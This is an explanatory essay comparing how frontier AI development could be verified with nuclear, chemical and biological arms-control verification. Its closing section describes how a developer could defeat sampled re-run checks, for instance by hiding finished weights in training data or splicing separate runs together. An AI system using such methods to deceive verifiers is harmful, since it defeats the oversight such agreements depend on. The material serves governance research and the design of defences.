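# The role of companies in verifying frontier AI development, compared with nuclear weapons

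## What verifying AI development means and who would be involved

Verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. The term is familiar from arms control, where states that agreed to limit their missiles wanted evidence that the other side was keeping its side of the agreement. Some researchers, and many people inside AI companies, now want something similar for artificial intelligence, so that governments or companies could agree to limit the most powerful systems and then check on one another. Verification matters because few parties will accept limits alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) notes that companies under a rule want their rivals under it too. Countries may also refuse to restrict their own firms unless they can see other countries doing the same.

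Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what happens on the computers inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible.

### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. *Developers* are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some writers instead use "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of danger, even if many other models have since passed that level. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow for both senses and expect verification to be much easier if only the leading models are of concern. One reason is that the compute needed to reach a given dangerous ability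 may fall over time. As it falls, more actors become able to break an agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*.

A developer makes a model in a *training run*, a long computation in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) until it does well on a large number of examples. *Compute* is the processing power this takes, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. California's 2025 act on frontier AI defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

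Some rough arithmetic gives a feel for that number. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Suppose it sustains 40 percent of that. Then 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips running for a hundred days. (Newer chips would get there sooner.)

Running a finished model is called *inference*, and putting it to use is called *deployment*. In *public deployment*, customers can use the model. In *internal deployment*, the developer uses it within the company, such as to write code or run experiments, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites the goal set by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could do all its work in internal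 deployment.

A *declaration* is a party's own account of what it has or does, such as how many chips it keeps at an address or how many training runs it did this year. Verification usually starts from declarations but cannot rely on them alone, because they may be false or incomplete. Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the party that tries to show its compliance and "Verifier" for the party that checks it. They limit verification to rules whose breach would leave evidence that a Verifier could in theory discover, which excludes a promise to build AI only with good intentions.

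*Detectability*, meaning whether anyone can notice an activity at all, is a lower standard than verification. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that infrared images could reveal undeclared data centres, because the chips give off heat that is hard to mask. But the images would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

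Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from verification, although the two often appear together. Such a test, called an *evaluation*, might measure how many of a set of hacking tasks a model can complete. Verification checks a party's conduct, such as whether a developer ran the test it promised, on the model it was about to release, and reported the true score. A developer can follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model. Some definitions of verification are broader and include testing the model itself. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board counts a model's capabilities among the things that AI verification should attest.

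### Three sample rules and what a verifier would have to see

The rule determines what a verifier has to observe. If, for example, the parties agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the verifier needs to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, how many hours they ran, and what they were doing.

The last of these is the hard one. At the 40 percent rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for twelve runs at the cap. To rule out even one forbidden run, the verifier has to account for more than 92 percent of the site's chip-hours. With ten such sites, less than one percent of their combined chip-hours can go unexplained, because a developer could spread a run across several sites. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers can do this with little loss of efficiency, so the verifier must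 also work out whether computations at different sites and times belong to the same model. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips; six of those would supply the 29,000 in the example above. And if the rule counts fine-tuning, as California's definition does, the verifier has to follow a model after its main training run ends.

A cap of this kind would slow AI progress without stopping it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the limit were below the compute developers commonly use. This is why there is interest in a second kind of rule, a halt to automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors.

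To check that rule, the verifier needs information from inside the developer. It could observe, for example, how the company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal use and service to customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this measure because a shift towards internal use, relative to public deployment, could suggest that AI is doing more of the research. Companies probably track these figures closely already, for cost reasons, though sorting the uses into categories takes some care. But the figures alone would not show how much of the research AI is doing, because an AI agent that repairs the billing system and one that invents a better training method both count as internal use. The verifier would also need to see what tasks the staff gave the agents, and what code and experiments the agents produced.

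Small experiments are also hard to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need more chips to learn which ones work at scale, which makes them easier to notice. A halt therefore looks easier to verify at a large, declared developer than in a rented room with one rack of machines.

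A verifier would have less to check for a waiting period than for a halt. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may be used to help improve the next. The verifier would mainly need to establish when the model was ready and when it was first used to work on its successor, though information about the second date is still held inside the company.

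The remaining sample rule is that models must be tested before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes similar proposals in Washington, where three bills would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

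A public release is easy to observe, but the verifier also has to establish that the test came first, that the tested model had the same weights and safeguards as the one on sale, and that the testers had enough access to do their job. Today developers generally give evaluators only what Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls "black box" access: they can question the model and read its answers, but cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or weights. Harack adds that a party that knows the test in detail can prepare its system to pass while defeating the test's purpose. If "release" includes internal deployment, the verifier must also confirm which model is running on the developer's own machines. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives this as an example of a claim that technical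 tools might one day prove.

### Who controls what

The evidence for these rules lies with a chain of organisations, most of them private companies. In order along the supply chain they are:

1. Makers of chip-making machines. They supply the equipment that a plant needs to produce advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.
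2. Chip manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. They turn designs into chips and could count new ones at the source. Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.
3. Chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei. They decide what functions a chip has, including any that could help to confirm its location or its use, and they hold records of their own sales.
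4. Cloud and data-centre operators. They house the chips and control the power, the network connections and the doors. They know which customer used how many chips and when, though not necessarily for what.
5. Developers. They hold the weights, the training code and data, and the records of experiments, and they employ the people who can explain them.
6. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR. They control their own tests and what they are willing to vouch for, but they depend on developers for access. Their place is becoming more formal in the United States, where companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).
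7. Governments. They make and enforce the law, license exports, run intelligence services and sign treaties. A government can order a company to open its doors, and it can also keep foreign inspectors out.

Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models. If a verifier checked Google's declarations as a developer against its data centre records, both would come from Google. When a developer rents chips from another firm, that firm has its own records, which are more useful to a verifier if the firm will share them.

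In nuclear verification, by contrast, states own the weapons and make the agreements, and they or an international agency carry out the inspections. This raises the questions of why companies should matter so much in verifying AI, and whether what they hold could substitute for anything states do in nuclear verification.

An agreement may also depend on what the companies want. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of the most senior, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If developers want the option to slow down later, an agreement might be easier to reach. But that wish might make little difference while each company is under pressure not to slow down first.

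Chip companies are in a different position because they make money by selling chips. Wasil and colleagues identify a group of verification methods, such as chips that report their own location, that would need agreements with the major hardware manufacturers. How much of the checking could rely on the chips themselves depends on whether those companies would cooperate, and on what terms.

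## Why states dominate nuclear verification, and where companies took part

Governments have run nuclear verification from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them from the uranium and plutonium in their power industries. It is tempting to infer that governments would have to do the same for AI, and that companies could do little except open their doors. The inference rests on four claims about the nuclear case:

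1. States own the weapons.
2. States own the material that goes into weapons, or license the companies that hold it.
3. Weapons and material are physical objects that leave traces.
4. Only states can sign an agreement and enforce it.

All four explanations are roughly true, but they may not matter equally. If nuclear verification worked because governments owned the weapons, frontier AI will be harder to verify, because private companies own the models. If nuclear verification worked mainly because governments licensed the material, or because the material is easy to trace, private ownership matters less than it seems to.

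### Who owns the weapons

Reporting was a simple part of nuclear verification because states own their nuclear weapons and didn't have to ask companies for the numbers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the START I treaty of 1991 and the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other where they kept their missiles and when they destroyed any. Each then checked the other's reports with satellites and 10 to 28 on-site inspections a year.

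*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the record of these three treaties and found a single accusation of secret and serious cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker did most of the review while working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

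State ownership did not make secrecy easier to deal with. In negotiating the SALT I agreements of 1972, the first to limit US and Soviet missiles, the Soviets refused any inspections because they feared espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites instead. Inspections began only in 1988, under the INF Treaty, and both sides kept hiding what they could. When New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, a soft cover concealed the warheads' design.

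### Who owns the material

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian government agency, ownership of all the country's fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fissile material in the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act allowed licensed companies to own the material themselves.

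The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most nuclear inspection today, opened for signature four years later. Countries that join it without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, which in practice includes material held by many private energy companies. So a government can let companies hold dangerous material and still have inspectors check it, if it licenses the companies and requires them to keep records of the material.

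The companies' commercial interests did affect the terms. Governments without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against those of the nuclear powers, which the treaty did not oblige to accept any. The nuclear powers then volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection, a step that Baker's sources describe as critical in easing the worry. Major uranium producers opposed inspection of mining and ore processing, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure. An IAEA report of 1998 knew of no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970. (The agency was, of course, reporting on itself.)

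### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. At a declared plant they work like this:

1. The operator measures its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it: how much of each type it has, in what form and in which part of the plant, and what has come in or gone out.
2. The state collects these accounts and reports them to the IAEA, along with the design of the plant.
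3. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with what they find. They count items, weigh containers, use radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They come about every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.
4. Before they leave, they put tamper-indicating seals on stored material or point cameras at it. If the seals are intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure everything again.
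5. Analysts look for discrepancies and ask the state to explain them. If the agency still cannot verify that the material is in peaceful use, it can report the state to the United Nations.

IAEA safeguards aim to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, the agency's estimate of the material needed to make one weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which needs more processing first. Critics argue that a weapon might need only between half and one-eighth as much.

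Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a cheating operator wants 8 kg. If *N* is the number of cans, *d* the number the operator has tampered with and β the chance of missing all of them, an inspector has to check about

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

cans. The operator could empty four cans. For a 90 percent chance of catching this (β = 0.1), the inspector must check about 175 of the 400, though a quick look or a rough weighing will do, because an empty can is easy to recognise. Or the operator could take 0.2 kg from each of 40 cans. Now about 22 checks are enough, but each has to be accurate enough to show that a can is a tenth short. Real inspectors therefore combine many quick measurements with a few careful ones. For the most sensitive material the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance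 of detection.

IAEA verification is fairly cheap. Baker puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) says the agency covers more than 1,300 facilities, so the budget comes to roughly $115,000 per facility. One reason the cost is low is that operators do most of the measuring, and inspectors only have to check their records.

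### How far the traces go

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. An inspector who wipes a cloth over a surface may also pick up particles that show what went on there. As of 2023, no state had tried to take a significant quantity of either from a plant under full safeguards.

Verification failed at secret facilities, where Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. Iraq came close to succeeding, and part of its programme was in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, and the IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. It allows inspectors to ask to visit almost any location in a country, but they still need to know where to look. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what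 turned out to be undeclared facilities, and in three of them tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began.

AI chips are physical too, so a verifier could count them much as the IAEA counts fuel rods. It is harder to establish what the chips have done. An inspector can still weigh plutonium in March that was stored in January, but a computation run in January is over, and a verifier needs a record of it made at the time.

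### Who signs and who enforces

The claim about signing and enforcing has the strongest support. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found three kinds of inspector: the parties themselves, a new organisation created for the task, and an existing organisation. Companies were not a category. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, an institution did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases.

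International inspectors also depend on states for enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties, and the IAEA can do little to a violator beyond withdrawing its own assistance. Once it reports a case to the United Nations, governments decide how to respond.

But after a state signs an agreement, someone still has to keep the accounts of nuclear material and let inspectors in. In three cases outside the power industry, governments needed something from private companies, and the companies responded quite differently in each.

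### Soviet inspectors at a private plant in Utah

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. To check that production had stopped, each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory, around the clock, for up to thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in Russia, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987.

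Hercules was a private company, and the plant was still making other rocket motors. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* says this was the only American defence plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection, and that the Soviet Union chose it. Elsewhere the Federation says the United States designated the plant, though both accounts attribute the choice to a government.

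Hercules worked with a US government detachment to put up two miles of nine-foot double fence around the 185-acre site, and all employees were trained on the treaty and on security. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed in and out each week. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle that left, examine any whose cargo was big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II, and patrol the fence. American escorts went with them "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more," in the words of the general in charge. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the general also praised Hercules for its cooperation "after a difficult start".

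Hercules could accept inspectors partly because the banned object was so large. A missile stage has to leave the factory on a truck, so the inspectors could work at the gate and never see the production line. An AI developer could not count on inspections stopping at the gate. Inspectors there could see new racks of chips arrive at a data centre, but a training run can start and finish without anything passing through the gate.

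The treaty rights were nearly all reciprocal, so the access Hercules had to give inspectors also depended on what its own government wanted in Russia. The United States insisted on a machine at Votkinsk that could take X-ray-like images of missile canisters, which gave the Soviets the right to install one in Utah, though they chose not to. If the United States and China ever agreed to inspect each other's data centres, American developers could likewise have to grant any access that Washington asked for in China.

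Companies also worked for the inspecting side. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for Hughes Technical Services, which had a $1.8 million contract to run the monitoring equipment under a military commander. A private firm can therefore supply most of an inspection team, at least when a government sends the team and a treaty gives it the right to be there.

### The chemical industry and its own inspections

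The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI because it extends well into ordinary private industry. Some chemicals used to make medicines, pesticides and fire retardants can also be used to make weapons. Member states must declare the relevant plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Most of the large American chemical companies campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association sent its president, Frederick Webber, to testify. He said the industry had begun with many of the same fears as the treaty's critics, above all about trade secrets (Senate Foreign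 Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). It had then, he said, spent some twenty years working with successive administrations, helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and repeatedly tested them in practice. The head of Hercules was among the chief executives who signed the association's letter of support.

The resulting rules put most of the burden on a few plants. According to Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, only 11 American facilities came under the strictest rules, which applied to chemical weapons agents and their closest precursors. Fewer than 35 handled enough of the next group of chemicals to be covered, and about 100 produced or traded more than 30 tons of common precursors. As many as 1,800 other companies only had to fill in a short form. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year,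 under ground rules that the government would negotiate with the OPCW with the company present.

The industry also had a financial reason to support the treaty. Members must restrict their chemical trade with countries that stay outside it, and American firms were exporting more than $60 billion of chemicals a year. Without these sanctions, which the US government had insisted on during the negotiations, the companies might have been less keen.

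Not all American businesses agreed. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the association represented 191 companies, but the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld's warning that large firms cope with regulation far better than small ones, so the rules might protect them from new competitors. Webber replied that a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million. People could easily have the same suspicion about AI rules that the leading developers help to write.

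Once the convention was in force, companies had limited power to keep inspectors out. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* explains that, except in an emergency, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. A company that objects can make the government ask a judge for a warrant. The President, however, may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, under the U.S. Code.

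In September 2000 a Pentagon official, Susan Koch, told Congress that US defence sites had hosted 270 inspections and monitoring rotations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. As far as the department knew, none had disclosed sensitive information (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). This is only indirect evidence about trade secrets, because military sites aren't commercial laboratories. The chemical industry continued to support the convention, and by 2016 its world federation had made that support a condition of membership, as Dooley told the treaty's members in *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

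### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, modeled on the chemical treaty, that would add declarations and visits. This time the affected industry was pharmaceuticals, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, accepted some kinds of inspection. It had urged the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* shows. In the talks on biological weapons, it accepted annual declarations and investigations where there was evidence of a breach, but it opposed visits to plants that nobody had accused of one. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier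 and colleagues, 2000), a joint paper by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, describes the two groups' disagreement over these visits and the points on which they agreed. Both wanted the managers of a private site, rather than the government, to decide what visitors could see.

According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett, 1998), PhRMA feared for its members' secrets and reputations and did not want expensive new regulations. The fear about secrets was reasonable, because a single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment and a visitor could carry it away in a tiny sample. PhRMA feared for reputations because the public might take any visit for an accusation.

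In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could save it. The International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) gives the speech by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, who argued mainly that the model for verifying chemical weapons bans doesn't fit biology. Only a limited number of plants make the precursors of chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognisable. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Mahley concluded that even the most intrusive inspections possible would not produce accurate or complete information. He also mentioned business and biodefence secrets as concerns.

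*Allergic Reaction*, which Rosenberg wrote shortly before the rejection, gives a different account of the industry's role. Rosenberg, who also co-wrote the joint paper for the Federation, argued that US officials had encouraged companies to complain and then used the complaints as cover for their own concerns. European drug companies, some of them parts of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments in support of the protocol. Other countries had reported twelve trial visits and concluded from every one that a plant could protect its confidential information. The American trade associations had taken no position on the final text.

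PhRMA's opposition certainly gave the US government a useful argument, but it is much less clear that it caused the protocol to fail. Mahley's argument about the number of facilities would have been just as strong if every drug company had been in favour, and if Rosenberg is right, a government that wanted the protocol could have persuaded the companies to support it.

A frontier AI developer has more in common with a drug company than with a chemical manufacturer. Its model weights, like a bacterial strain, hold much of its value in a form that a thief could copy. Mahley's other objection applies less to frontier AI, at least for now, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips in big data centres, and there are not tens of thousands of those. (It does apply to small AI experiments, which a researcher can run almost anywhere.)

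### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Baker is fairly hopeful about verification, but only for limits on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, with verification features on the chips themselves. For each obstacle, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as bad. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear missiles. Companies might not want inspectors near their hardware, but states have let the IAEA put cameras near secret centrifuge designs.

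The conclusion depends on two preparations. Someone has to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data or code. Governments should also set up a modest verification system early, with rules they can tighten later. The IAEA began with only research reactors, when states would have considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The agency's later improvements spread fastest when it could make them under its existing powers, but the Additional Protocol needed each country's separate agreement, and many countries still had not adopted it by 2023.

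The argument is good evidence that no single obstacle has to prevent an agreement. It is weaker evidence that an AI agreement could overcome all the obstacles at once, as it might have to, because different nuclear agreements overcame different ones. The first preparation is also the hardest technical problem in the field, so much of the optimism depends on solving it.

Baker lists several ways in which verifying AI differs from verifying nuclear weapons. The world had seen what nuclear weapons do before anyone negotiated limits on them, while some dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023. Computation, unlike nuclear work, leaves no particles for inspectors to detect. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to examine software, chips or AI models to decide whether someone broke a rule. One difference makes AI easier to verify, since far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can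 supply or process uranium.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI changes faster than weapons do, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. They also argue that AI is harder to verify because it has so many civilian uses, while the nerve agent sarin has none. That comparison seems a little unfair, because chemical inspectors spend much of their time on chemicals that do have civilian uses. Their point about pay is stronger. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A verifier could hire contractors, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, but many people able to inspect a frontier developer will have worked for it or a rival.

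*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether 24 tools that the IAEA uses could work for AI, and examines three in detail. It rates a shared database of public information, such as news reports, patents and chip shipments, as high for feasibility because researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium. Developers already publish some information about their models and might publish more in the hope of avoiding stricter laws, but they can stop whenever they like. An itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre rates low because it needs an authority that can compel companies to supply it.

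That last tool is the counterpart of the material accounts that nuclear safeguards depend on. Companies and researchers could start on the two easier tools now, but neither would let a verifier conclude that nothing is missing. The verifier needs a complete inventory to conclude that, and nuclear operators produce one because their governments require it.

The four cases compare as follows.

| | Owner | Detectability | Commercial secrets | Who must admit inspectors |
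|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States | Satellites can see missile bases; stored warheads are harder to find | Few; the main secrets are military | The states in the treaty, and any contractor whose plant it covers |
| Civil nuclear power | State and private operators, under licence | Material is radioactive and measurable; secret plants have escaped inspectors | Some, such as centrifuge designs | The state, which must make its operators comply |
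| Chemicals | Mostly private companies | Large plants are recognisable, and samples can show what they make | Many, in products and processes | The state; in the US, the company consents or the government gets a warrant |
| Frontier AI | Private developers, cloud operators and chip owners | Large data centres are visible; the computations inside are not | Very many, including model weights and training methods | Nobody yet, under any international agreement |

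## What AI developers hold that a verifier needs

Nuclear safeguards depend on accounts that plant operators keep, and AI developers seem the natural choice to keep the equivalent for AI. The argument that a verifier must get its evidence from developers is that they own or rent most of the compute, they hold the weights, code and logs, and only their staff can say what a computation was for. On this argument, outsiders can't fill the gaps by studying what a developer sells, because much of the use of a new model happens inside the company.

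### Who has the compute

Companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

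States own fewer AI chips than labels such as "sovereign AI" suggest. About 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to sovereign AI projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of these projects too. Epoch's figures for China count chips sold to companies based there, whoever controls those companies.

Frontier developers, however, use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million, for a total of about 6.1 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of more than 15 million, so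 the five used roughly 40 percent. These estimates are loose, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, though the top developers' share may grow a lot within a few years.

So the premise is false as worded. Developers do, almost by definition, control the work on the chips where they train frontier models, but a verifier enforcing a cap on training can't ignore the other 60 percent, because somebody could train a forbidden model there.

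OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A verifier can compare these companies' bills with the developer's declarations. If a developer declared 500,000 busy chips in March but was billed for 600,000, the verifier could ask about the other 100,000. The bills are weaker evidence in an agreement between rival states, because a government could get the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer to cheat together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for this case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

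### Records, people and internal use

Developers have much more to offer a verifier when it comes to records. Baker and colleagues propose that, under rules for frontier AI, developers declare their model weights, training and usage data, training code and some intermediate results, none of which appears in a cloud company's bills.

Without such records, a computation is hard to interpret even for someone who can measure it, since training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic. An outside expert with the code and logs could work out a good deal about what a computation was for, but staff can say whether the records are complete and which of two similar runs was an experiment for the next model. Quite a lot of people could do this. Published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, although the companies count contributors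 differently.

When a company uses a model internally, the outside effects could take a long time to appear, especially if the company is using the model for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the other half for inference. Customers could not test the research and development work.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the verifier's job into four questions:

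1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there any undeclared data centres?

A cheater can succeed if even one of these questions goes unanswered, so a verification system is about as good as its method for answering the hardest one.

The paper then describes six "layers" of verification, any one of which a verifier could in principle use to answer all four questions. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate equipment, either to record network traffic or to take physical measurements such as power use, with re-runs of declared work to back up the measurements. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. With several layers in place, a cheater has to get past all of them. If three independent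 layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it seven times in eight.

The layers cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technical layers.

### Declaring work and re-running samples

The simplest check begins with a register in which the developer records each training run's data, settings, random seed and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. This is enough for someone else to repeat the run. The verifier adds up the chip-hours that all the declared work needed and compares the total with the chip-hours the data centre had available. If too few are left over for a forbidden run, the developer passes. Scher and Thiergart think developers could have such registers within a year.

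This accounting is imprecise, though, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations might therefore use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows every developer the extra operations, a developer that avoids the repetition can use a third of its allowance for something else.

The register could also be false, so the verifier would re-run some of the work it records. For training, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on a separate computer and compares the result with the developer's. For inference, it repeats a random sample of questions. This check requires more from the developer than any other, because the verifier's computer needs the weights, the code and the data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it is one to five years away, because it first requires a data centre that both sides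 trust.

A modest number of re-runs goes a long way. Suppose a developer has falsified a fraction *p* of the segments in its log, and the verifier re-runs *k* segments chosen at random. Each re-run misses the fraud with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 percent of segments are falsified and a verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one falsified segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This holds whether the log has a hundred thousand segments or a hundred million.

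How small a falsification the verifier needs to catch depends on how much compute the log covers. For one site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of a year's work is only about an eighth of a training run at the 10²⁶ cap, but for ten such sites it is more than a whole run. The verifier would then want to catch falsification of 0.1 percent of the log, which takes about 3,200 re-runs for a 96 percent chance of detection.

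The formula assumes that the developer can't change the log after learning which segments the verifier has picked, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If a re-run exposes only half of them, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. A developer might be able to lower it further. For example, its training code could copy in finished weights hidden in the training data, and a re-run would reproduce this exactly. A developer could also join pieces of different runs and present them as one. Every piece would pass a re-run, and a random sample would probably miss the few false steps where the pieces join.

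Baker and colleagues list defences such as making the developer start from verifiably random weights and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tried these in only a few experiments. Another defence, putting the training data in random order, doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training.

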